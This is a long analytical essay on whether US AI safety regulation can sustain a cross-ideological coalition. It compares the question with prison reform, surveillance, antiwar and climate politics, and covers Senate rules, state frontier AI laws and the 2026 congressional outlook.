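# Can AI Safety Regulation Build Durable Coalitions Across Ideological Lines?

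## What a cross-ideological coalition is and what would make it durable

AI safety regulation requires companies to guard against large-scale harm from frontier AI, the term policymakers use for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such harm could include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI in 2025, but Congress has passed no general law. A federal law would need votes from both parties, and observers disagree about whether supporters can win those votes and how long their alliance would last.

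A cross-ideological coalition is an alliance that includes people from the left and right wings, who may support the same policy for different reasons. Centrist bipartisanship is agreement between the moderates or leaders of both parties, often against their wings. It is the older model in Washington, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization* credits it with some of the major laws of recent decades, including the 1980s tax overhaul, the growth of Medicaid in the 1990s and the school reforms of the 2000s. The think tank New America, which studied the alternative as "transpartisanship", describes policies that unlikely allies from the left and right champion before centrist elites do. Reason's *The Left/Right Alliance That Cut Pentagon Spending* cites resistance to government surveillance as one case in which such allies came to the same idea from very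 different worldviews.

Interest in such alliances grew as the parties polarized. In an article that New America (2017) excerpted, Heather Hurlburt recalled that advocates of these alliances thought purity tests had left party leaders with little incentive to work with the other party. But because the parties were closely matched, they reasoned, outsider factions could still assemble a cross-party majority.

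### Three ways to reach the same majority

Suppose a legislature has seven members, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. Members 1 to 4 belong to the left party, members 5 to 7 belong to the right party, and a bill needs four votes to pass. Very different alliances can produce the same 4–3 result.

| Type of vote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist bipartisanship | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
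| Ends against the middle | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Party line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

In the centrist vote, the four winners are next to one another on the left-right line. Their bill is a compromise between what members 3 and 6 would each have chosen. If member 6 withdraws, the other three can move the text a little to the left and gain member 2. In an ends-against-the-middle vote, the most liberal and most conservative members vote together against the moderates, and they can't replace a lost member this way. If the bill were simply a point on the left-right line, member 4, who is between members 1 and 7, would also support anything they both preferred to current law. Since member 4 opposes the bill, something other than its left-right position must explain the vote.

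One explanation is that the members are voting on a question that the left-right line does not capture, such as how far to trust intelligence agencies. In 2013 Justin Amash, a conservative Republican, proposed an amendment to defund the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It lost in the House by 12 votes. LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* statistically tested several explanations of the vote, leaving out first-term members. Members further from the center, in either direction, were more likely to support the amendment. Liberals supported it more than conservatives did, and party made no clear difference once the analysis took ideology into account. The American Civil Liberties Union had urged a yes vote from the left and FreedomWorks from the right, but moderates defeated the amendment.

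Legislators at opposite ends of the ideological spectrum can also oppose the same bill for opposite reasons. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026), a paper on measuring legislators' positions, gives the example of the "Squad", a group of left-wing House Democrats. Its members have voted against Democratic bills they thought were not progressive enough, alongside Republicans who thought the same bills were not conservative enough.

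The two cases look alike in a vote tally but have very different prospects. Amash's supporters agreed on a text and lacked only the votes to pass it. The Squad and the Republicans had no text in common, so they could do no more together than defeat a bill. A blocking coalition can stop a measure, whether or not its members agree on one to pass. An enacting coalition agrees on one text and has the votes to make it law.

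The party-line row of the table shows where an issue ends up after partisan sorting, in which people come to hold the position that matches their party. Much of this sorting comes from party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about which side supporters should take. Advocates who want to prevent sorting work on framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes certain values or problems. They can defend the same testing rule for AI models as a matter of national security or as a check on corporate power, and each framing will attract some people and put off others.

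### Three tests of durability

A durable coalition survives a change of president, a crisis and the drafting of an actual bill.

A new president changes who will hold the power in question. A Republican who distrusts federal agencies under a Democrat may trust them under a Republican, and many Democrats do the reverse. This partisan effect is strong, but legislators can overcome it, as liberals did when they voted for the Amash amendment to restrain the Obama administration.

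A crisis changes what people fear, so limits on spying look more dangerous after a terrorist attack than they did before. An AI disaster would probably increase demand for regulation, but it could also lead lawmakers to rush through whatever measure officials or companies had ready, which might suit only one wing of the coalition. A mild example began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation until then, briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release. The order that came out in June set up a voluntary scheme.

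Drafting may be the hardest of the tests. People who agree that AI companies need oversight must still settle which companies a law covers, who checks their work, what the penalties are and whether states may go further. New York's bill at first required outside evaluation of models. Industry fought the requirement fiercely, and legislators removed it before the governor signed the bill. California's legislators added a similar requirement to their bill in July 2025 and later removed it. CSIS warns that disagreements over definitions and scope, which can seem small, have often held up legislation.

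A coalition's durability is separate from the durability of the laws it passes. A permanent statute stays in force after the coalition behind it has broken up, and a coalition can last for decades without passing anything.

### The rules of Congress

Neither of the cross-party majorities in the seven-member legislature would be large enough to pass most bills in Congress. In the Senate, opponents can delay a vote on most bills without limit, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Often the threat is enough, because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes, the majority leader may keep a threatened bill off the floor, and its supporters may accept changes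 they dislike to avoid a filibuster. Budget bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes, but strict limits on their contents would make it hard to include safety duties for AI companies.

The House can pass a bill by simple majority under its ordinary procedures. It can also suspend the rules, a faster procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 votes if every member votes. In 2021 and 2022 the House took up 71% of its measures this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025). It approved nearly all of them, but the Senate passed only 175 of the 607 House bills among them. A bill that falls short of two-thirds may still have majority support, and the House can take it up again under ordinary rules. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

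With seven members, three-fifths and two-thirds majorities both require five votes, so any three members could block. The centrists would need a fifth member from one of the wings, and the wings would need a moderate.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it, can reverse this advantage. Opponents of a permanent law need a majority to repeal it, but when a law is due to expire, its defenders must find the votes to renew it. Time limits can also make a disputed measure easier to accept. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years, meaning that federal law would displace state laws on the same matter, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also extend a 2015 law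 on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

Supporters of a measure that cannot pass alone often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense bill. A member who dislikes the addition must then accept it or vote against the whole package. Many of these bills come up in a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the following January 3, when members who have lost their seats can still vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024* (2026) counts one after every election since 2000. Those sessions produced 49 regular spending acts, 26 stopgap spending measures, and annual defense bills.

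### What frontier AI safety laws require

State laws are the working model for a federal law. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, and found four common duties. A company must write a safety plan, assess its models' dangerous capabilities, take steps to reduce the risks, and publish the plan, often with sensitive passages removed. Most of the bills also require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The usual deadline in California, Illinois and Massachusetts is 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

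The laws apply to few companies. California's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Agreement weakens when the duties go beyond planning and disclosure. California and New York leave outside testing optional, while the bill that Illinois approved in 2026 makes it mandatory. Some proposals would also let officials order a company to correct a danger. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals have failed and that modest ones, close to what leading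 companies already do, have become law. Broad support for modest rules is therefore weak evidence of support for stronger ones.

### Surveillance as a comparison

Federal AI safety politics is only a few years old, too recent to show how well a coalition lasts. Surveillance politics has a longer record. Since the Patriot Act of 2001, liberals and conservatives worried about civil liberties have worked together under presidents of both parties, through terrorist attacks and the drafting of several bills. Until it lapsed in June 2026, Section 702, one of the powers they contested, let agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants and swept in some Americans' messages.

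The comparison has a serious weakness, because surveillance reform restrains government, whereas an AI safety law gives government power over companies. A conservative who distrusts federal agencies has reason to support surveillance reform but also to oppose an AI regulator, unless they distrust large technology companies more. Liberals tend to be more comfortable with regulating business, but they may hesitate to give new power to a president they oppose. The two causes also face different opponents, since intelligence agencies argue from secret knowledge of threats, while AI companies bring money and technical expertise.

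Congressional inaction also has different effects on surveillance and AI safety. A coalition can end a surveillance power that has a sunset clause by blocking its renewal. But a coalition that wants a federal AI safety law has to pass one, because companies face no new federal duties if Congress does nothing. The history of surveillance coalitions is more relevant to fights over preemption, where opponents can keep state AI laws in force by blocking a federal bill.

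### Congress in December 2026

In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. Democrats then won both chambers. The Associated Press reported in *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) that the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and the outgoing Republican majorities remain in charge until then.

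Democrats will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate, so even a united party will need Republican votes to pass an AI safety law. Mesa describes a plan by Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Republican, to let bipartisan bills pass the Senate by simple majority, but the rule change itself needs 67 votes. Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. "I'll become Mr. Veto," he said before the election, in an interview quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. They will have to agree on some legislation, including the 12 annual spending bills.

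There are three competing views on the prospects for AI safety in this setting. The first view is that a lasting coalition is possible because left and right each have their own reasons to want checks on AI companies. The second is that the issue will divide by party as voters learn their side's position from leaders, donors and campaigns. The third is that only narrow laws will last, and that Congress will pass them only in the short periods when events or deadlines force it to act.

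## The case that AI safety can hold left and right together

Most of the people who argue that a left-right alliance on AI can last are trying to build one. They include populist conservatives, progressive Democrats, and campaigners who write statements for both to sign. Their argument has four premises: each wing has its own reason to distrust AI companies, AI harms both parties' voters, neither party owns the issue yet, and people with different reasons can support the same policy. If all four are true, the alliance does not require left and right to agree on values.

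### Why each wing distrusts AI companies

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the populist conservative case in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He attacked transhumanism, the ambition to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, which he attributed to much of the technology elite. *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Artificial intelligence threatens the common man's liberty." Hawley predicted that AI would put millions of people out of work, drivers among the first, and add to the power of companies that already control much of the news. He wanted to reserve most jobs for humans, let people sue over the use of their data, and have the government inspect all frontier AI systems.

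The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, is more concerned with children and the home. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, its senior fellow Michael Toscano told Weigel (2025) that the president needed to hear from religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Toscano blamed Trump's unpopular AI policy on an adviser, the investor David Sacks, whose interests he thought conflicted with those of Trump's voters.

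The left mainly objects to the industry's wealth and political influence. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told reporters that the AI industry "controls this White House". Weigel thought such attacks came easily to Democrats, who could treat harmful chatbots as their party had treated tobacco in the 1990s. Richard Blumenthal, the other Connecticut senator, has focused on testing. In September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites, he and Hawley asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced models. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

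Hawley's and Murphy's reasons overlap, since both object to a few companies holding so much power. But Murphy also uses his argument to attack a Republican president, so it will lose some of its force when Trump leaves office.

Each wing also has doubters. An article in The American Conservative called it "a silly idea" that transhumanism is conservatism's main enemy. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) that the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown, and asked why Congress could not just use existing laws. Such suspicion is a problem for the first premise because many warnings about catastrophic AI come from people who work at AI companies, and someone who distrusts the companies may distrust the warnings too.

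### Shared harms and unclaimed ground

Lost jobs, chatbots that harm children and higher electricity bills affect Republican and Democratic households alike. PBS's *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* cited an estimate by the consulting firm ICF that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. Opposition to data centers has spread to rural Texas, a Republican stronghold. Dan Osborn, an independent Senate candidate in Nebraska, said he had little in common with a committed Trump supporter he met at a town hall in 2026, but that they agreed completely when he asked about AI and data centers.

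This is better evidence for an alliance against data centers than for one on AI safety. A farmer who opposes a data center next door may have no opinion on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Campaigners hope that opposition to data centers will lead to concern about AI safety, but in some polls environmental worries about data centers far outrank worries about AI.

The claim that no party owns the issue was easier to defend in 2025, when Weigel found worries about AI in both parties. It still had some support in August 2026, when Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) described Democratic presidential hopefuls avoiding a position on Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause, while many Republicans and some Democrats who had been close to AI companies now tried to prove their opposition. In September, however, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying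 humanity as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother" innovation, as Solender reported. By December 1, the leading 2028 candidates had drawn clear dividing lines, according to Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026).

### Different reasons for one policy

The fourth premise has a precedent in prison reform. Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, found that liberals and conservatives had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Liberals tended to see mass imprisonment as a product of racism and profiteering. Conservatives saw big government out of control, and many evangelicals believed that offenders could find redemption. Neither side had to accept the other's reasons to vote for shorter sentences or more drug treatment.

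The same reasoning applies to a rule requiring companies to submit their models for testing, because it binds them the same way whatever legislators' motives for passing it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows how drafters can use this. Its list of risks for the government to evaluate includes loss of control and weaponization by foreign adversaries, along with damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

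The broadest cross-party statement so far is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized it through meetings in several places, the last in New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader, Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies. They endorsed 33 principles, including labels for bots and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms, but participants in New Orleans did not have to choose a regulator or set fines.

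The AI Pact of August 2026 asked candidates to make five promises, including support for mandatory safety reviews of AI models, a dividend for workers from AI profits, and a right for consumers and companies to sue over harms. The Political Integrity Project, a group opposed to money in politics, wrote the pact and left out a ban on new data centers partly so that candidates with ties to labor unions could sign. Republicans had entertained similar ideas. Trump had discussed a worker dividend with AI executives, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had temporarily halted data center construction. Yet when the pact had more than 15 signers, all were Democrats except Osborn. One founder, Daniel Lobo-Lewis, said that Republicans were welcome, but the project's money came from a progressive political action committee.

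### How such alliances recruit

In the 1990s a conservative who wanted fewer people in prison could easily look like a liberal, so prison reformers needed someone whose conservatism was beyond doubt to make their case. Charles Colson, a former aide to President Nixon, was such a person. He became a born-again Christian during the Watergate scandal, served seven months in prison and founded a prison ministry in 1976. Dagan and Teles attribute much of his influence to his strict orthodoxy on other issues, such as abortion.

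Colson's colleague Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had also served time, did much of the recruiting. He first asked friends from his decades in the conservative movement for small favors, such as a phone call or a written endorsement, which led some to do more. The anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist had urged Republicans in 1993 to make crime an election issue, but he was willing to listen when people he respected made the case for reform. By 2010 the group had won over Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, and each new supporter made the next one easier to recruit. In *Prison Break*, Dagan and Teles call this effect "identity vouching". A review in Reason explained that people become willing to consider an unorthodox idea when a leader or organization they trust supports it.

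Vouching worked because the reformers applied the old conservative demand that government programs prove their results to prisons, rather than asking conservatives to adopt liberal arguments. This let politicians change position while keeping "their conservative identity intact", in the words of Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016). Outside money also helped. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, hired a conservative pollster to test messages, paid for conservative speakers and supplied states with worked-out policies. A liberal foundation also funded conservative groups. "They use different words, which is what we want them to do," its program officer Seema Gajwani told Dagan and Teles.

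Public First Action, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, is trying something similar. It has ties to separate political committees for Republicans and Democrats and to a bipartisan one, and its first ad supported two bills by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to build support among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). This follows the prison reformers' method more closely than the AI Pact does, but money is a poor substitute for Colson's decades of work. Dagan and Teles thought that personal stories like his protected reformers from the suspicion that the other side had bought them. AI campaigners already face such accusations. A spokesman for the industry's main campaign fund told Weigel that Alex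 Bores, the New York Democrat who sponsored the state's AI safety bill, was a tool of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety work.

### How long the prison alliance lasted

The alliance was at its strongest for about ten years. In 2007 Texas put about $240 million into treatment and other alternatives to prison, and in 2008 Congress passed the Second Chance Act to help released prisoners. Teles recalled in Cato Unbound's *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (2016) that prospects still looked good at the end of 2015. The alliance peaked in 2018 with the First Step Act, which reduced some federal sentencing disparities. Trump signed it after pressing reluctant Senate leaders to bring it to the floor, according to Washington Monthly's *Criminal Justice Reform Isn't Dead* (2026). By then the alliance had survived a change of president and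 the drafting of several bills.

The criminal justice reform coalition did less well when crime rose after the pandemic. Teles had warned, at an event described in New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform*, that concern about crime could divide the parties again. Republican legislators later undid some of the earlier measures, as Reason's *Red States Are Reversing Criminal Justice Reform* reported. Still, Just Security counted 35 states that passed at least one reform in 2025, often with votes from both parties, though the pace had slowed.

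Republicans took up prison reform after voters had stopped worrying much about crime, so they had little to lose by changing position. Public attention to AI, by contrast, is rising. That helps a left-right alliance while anger at AI companies is popular on both sides, but it also gives each party more reason to claim the issue for itself.

### Shared distrust without a shared remedy

Dagan and Teles doubted that others could copy the prison alliance on issues that require more regulation, taxes or spending. They thought its approach suited causes that campaigners can present as limits on the state, such as surveillance reform. Conservatives had turned against prisons by extending their distrust of government to guards and prosecutors, and the same distrust could extend to officials who test AI models. Law enforcement agencies resisted many of the prison reforms, but no group central to the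 Republican Party blocked them. AI campaigners, by contrast, face opposition from the president and from an industry with a $100 million campaign fund.

Senators differed over remedies at a hearing on September 30, 2026. Hawley promoted a bill he had announced the day before, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. Roll Call reported that most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stayed closer to Trump and stressed competition with China.

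Supporters of the alliance can answer that some remedies need no new regulator. Courts can hold companies liable, and Hawley, the AI Pact's signers and many progressives all want to make lawsuits easier. They would still have to agree on details such as what an injured person must prove. Hawley's plan would require proof of recklessness, whereas Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Lawsuits also usually come after the damage, so they are a weak answer to the disasters that worry safety advocates most.

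State laws offer another way around federal agencies. Hawley defends them as federalism, while Murphy sees them as protection from a White House under industry influence. For these different reasons, both voted with the majority in 2025, when the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws 99–1. That coalition only had to block the ban, so its members did not have to agree on what any state law should require.

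The best reply is that populist conservatives distrust government less than the objection assumes. Hawley wants federal inspection of frontier models, and his bill with Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test them. On September 16, 2026, the conservative Institute for Family Studies joined Public Citizen, Common Cause and 17 other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. But most of the groups that signed with the institute were consumer, progressive or AI safety groups. The letter answers the objection for one part of the right, and that part has so far won over few Republican senators.

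### What the view predicts

If the optimists are right, Hawley and his allies will keep supporting government testing after January 2027, when Democrats control Congress and would get much of the credit for a law. Progressives will also accept a testing program even while Trump appoints the people who run it. More Republicans will join, mostly because people they already trust urge them to, and the two sides will agree on who inspects the models and what happens when one fails.

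It would count heavily against the optimists if conservative groups withdrew once a draft bill gave a specific agency power over companies, or if Republicans abandoned a bill they had supported because Democrats had taken it up. It would also count heavily against them if left and right spent several more years joining to defeat bans on state laws but never agreed on a federal law of their own. A filibuster or a veto could stop a bill without proving the optimists wrong, since an alliance can agree on a text and still lack the votes.

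## The case that AI safety will divide along party lines

People who doubt that a left-right alliance can last expect Republicans to abandon AI safety once Democrats take it up, or Democrats to abandon it once a Republican president does. Their argument draws less on anything specific to AI than on a pattern political scientists have traced on other issues. A new issue starts without a party label. Then a president or party leader takes a side, and the other party finds that it gains by opposing. Voters learn which position their party holds, activists and donors reward the politicians who hold it, and those who break with their party suffer politically. An alliance can break up this way even if no one has learned anything new about the policy.

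### How an issue gets a party label

Carmines and Stimson (1986) traced this process for racial desegregation in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*. They measured the parties' positions using roll-call votes from both chambers of Congress between 1945 and 1980, and voters' views using national surveys. In the late 1940s Republicans were the more liberal party on race, because southerners had so much weight among Democrats. The Senate began to change after the 1958 elections, when liberal Democrats replaced many liberal northern Republicans. Yet when a 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 56% of voters saw no difference and the rest split almost evenly. Voters began to tell the parties apart only shortly before 1964. Their views on race then started to line up with their party, about four years after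 the Senate began to change.

In the statistical model, what people knew about the parties' positions affected sorting only through how they felt about the parties, so noticing a difference between the parties was not enough to sort voters.

If AI follows a similar schedule, a 2026 poll that finds Republicans and Democrats close together is weak evidence that they will stay close. The leading candidates for 2028 have only just set out where they disagree, and voters may take years to follow them.

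The theory is much less useful for predicting whether AI will divide the parties at all. Carmines and Stimson chose race because other analysts had identified it as the issue most likely to realign the parties. They thought that most issues interest only specialists and the people directly affected, and that voters ignore most of the signals politicians send. They wrote that such realignments are "almost unknowable" beforehand, even though they look inevitable afterward.

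### When a president takes a side

A party can have good reason to oppose a proposal that many of its members would otherwise like. Frances Lee argued in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) that because the president is a party's most visible leader, a presidential success helps that party's members of Congress, while their opponents gain little and may be hurt by it.

She tested the idea on about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Nearly 4,000 of them concerned matters on which the parties did not clearly disagree on ideology, such as a mission to Mars, according to an article by Ezra Klein that Longreads excerpted. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reported that 39% of these votes split along party lines when the president took no position and 56% did when the president took one.

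The effect is large, though 44% of the votes with a presidential position did not split the parties. Presidents also choose what to speak about, and they may prefer subjects that already divide Congress. Lee controlled for the content of the votes, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Trump has dismissed the most serious warnings about AI, but his administration has considered some oversight, so Republicans who want to follow him could defend several positions. Lee's result also suggests that if advocates win Trump over, a safety law associated with him could lose Democratic votes.

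Congress already votes by party more than it used to. Lesniewski and Kelly's *Vote studies* reports that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of roll calls in 2025. The previous record was 74.6%, in 2023. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so these figures don't mean that most laws now pass on party lines. But a senator who joins the other party on AI will be doing something increasingly rare.

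### Why voters follow

In a 2013 experiment, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus asked people about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children. They varied the strength of the arguments people read and whether the parties appeared far apart. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), participants moved toward their own party's position only when they had read that the parties were polarized. Those participants also judged arguments for their party's position more favorably.

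This suggests that reports that AI has become a partisan issue may help to make it one. However, *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?* (2017) argues that stories about a divided public lead people to moderate their views on issues, because they dislike the division, but also to dislike the other party more. The two results are compatible, since Druckman and his colleagues described a split between party leaders and the later work concerned a split among ordinary citizens. Both are bad for a cross-party alliance, which needs politicians to work openly with people their voters dislike.

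### What happened to the antiwar movement

Activists and donors can desert a cause when their party wins. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Heaney and Rojas collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2009. Although Barack Obama kept troops in Iraq and escalated the war in Afghanistan after becoming president in January 2009, the share of demonstrators who were Democrats fell from 37% that month to 19% in November, according to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan press release. The share who belonged to third parties rose from 16% to 34%, and the movement broke into smaller and more radical groups.

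The antiwar movement began to decline before Obama took office. After Democrats won Congress in 2006, movement leaders stopped sponsoring lobby days just when they were best placed to pressure Congress, according to a passage from Heaney and Rojas's later book quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*. Between 2007 and 2009, the largest rallies shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to a few hundred. Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes had been more likely to attend, so many of them were probably protesting against President Bush as much as against the wars.

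Heaney and Rojas (2015) acknowledged in *Social Movements in a Polarized America* that burnout and the financial crisis also hurt the movement. They gave more weight to party because the losses were disproportionately among Democratic activists, organizations, legislators and funders, whereas burnout and lack of money should have affected everyone. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on a single movement.

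AI safety has never drawn crowds that large, so the closer parallel is with the groups and donors that have recently taken it up. Democrats who attack AI companies mainly for being Trump's allies could lose interest once their own party has to write the laws.

The least well-documented part of the argument is that politicians are punished for breaking with their party. According to Franklin and Fix, activists in 2013 threatened primary challenges against House Republicans who did so, at a time when many were unhappy about Speaker John Boehner's working relationship with Obama. Such a threat can change how a member votes, but it is weaker evidence of punishment than a lost seat.

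### The climate precedent

Climate change went through most of this sequence within about 15 years. Gallup first asked Americans in 1997 when the effects of global warming would begin. The table shows the percentage in each party who said they had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

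| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

Republicans also became less likely to blame human activity for rising temperatures. The share who did fell from 52% in 2001 to 28% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 72% to 90%. In a survey that Pew Research Center (2026) published in May, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change.

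In 2008, Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, had nearly identical positions on climate, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016), but their voters were already 34 points apart. That gap is hard to explain as simply each party's voters copying their presidential candidate.

Some voters may choose their position on an issue by rejecting whatever the other party's leaders endorse. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that skepticism about climate science rose after Democratic leaders spoke up for it (summarized in Big Think). An experiment with about 3,000 people also supported this explanation. The best-known climate campaigner of the period was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president whose film came out in 2006.

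Republican voters may therefore turn against AI safety rules even if their own leaders don't attack those rules. Bernie Sanders's campaign for a pause could have that effect, and so could a list of AI Pact signers made up almost entirely of Democrats.

Organized opposition then gave Republican politicians a reason to follow. In 2009, Americans for Prosperity and other groups funded by conservative donors directed the anger of the Tea Party, a movement against Obama's agenda, at climate legislation. Doubt about climate science became the norm among Republican officials and activists, and by 2015 Republicans in Congress were voting almost unanimously against environmental measures. Dunlap and colleagues also attribute the failure of climate legislation to other causes, including the recession, the low priority the White House first gave it and environmental groups' reliance on corporate partners.

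### Issues that took another course

Human spaceflight and space science remain largely free of partisanship in Congress, according to The Planetary Society's *The consensus problem*, even though presidents have often announced plans for both. This is partly because each party has local jobs to protect in the space budget. The centers that run human spaceflight are in states such as Alabama and Texas, which now mostly elect Republicans, while NASA's science centers are in California and Maryland, which mostly elect Democrats. A president can divide the Senate over one mission without making space policy as a whole partisan.

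AI safety rules bring few jobs to anyone's district, so they lack the protection that local jobs provide. Data centers bring some jobs, but they have also drawn opposition in both parties' territory.

Parties can trade positions on an issue, as they did on race. By 1980 Democrats were more liberal than Republicans on desegregation in every region, the reverse of 1945. This gives coalition builders only limited encouragement, because the parties held similar positions for just a few years while they were switching. Opinion on the National Security Agency's surveillance also shifted, and by 2013 the parties' voters differed little, just as their leaders agreed, as Good Authority's *Partisanship in Everything* (2013) pointed out.

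### Information and divided parties

One objection is that party cues have less influence when people know something about the policy. In a 2015 experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, Bolsen and Druckman found that politicized information reduced support for the technologies. Warnings about such information, corrections, and requests to weigh the evidence carefully all helped restore support. Public education about AI might work the same way, particularly if it reaches people before the parties take firm positions.

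But outside an experiment, people usually get their information together with party cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the best predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives. Those who followed politics were learning what conservatives were supposed to think. Exposure to news had no effect on their doubts about evolution, so political leaders cannot move every belief. Few voters have a settled opinion on how to test a frontier model, which makes that question more like climate change than evolution. Someone who has lost a job to AI, or whose child was harmed after using a chatbot, may be harder for political leaders to persuade.

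Another objection is that AI divides each party internally, as it has divided Hawley from Trump. Politicians may hesitate to make a party cause of an issue that splits their own donors and voters.

Internal conflict can delay sorting by party, but it stops mattering once one faction wins. Race split the Democratic Party much more deeply than AI safety has, yet it still became a partisan issue. Northern liberals struggled with southern conservatives for about six years and won control of the party's direction by 1964, and the parties then moved apart. Business was also divided over climate, and by 2007 more and more companies had accepted the need to limit emissions, but the climate coalition still broke up.

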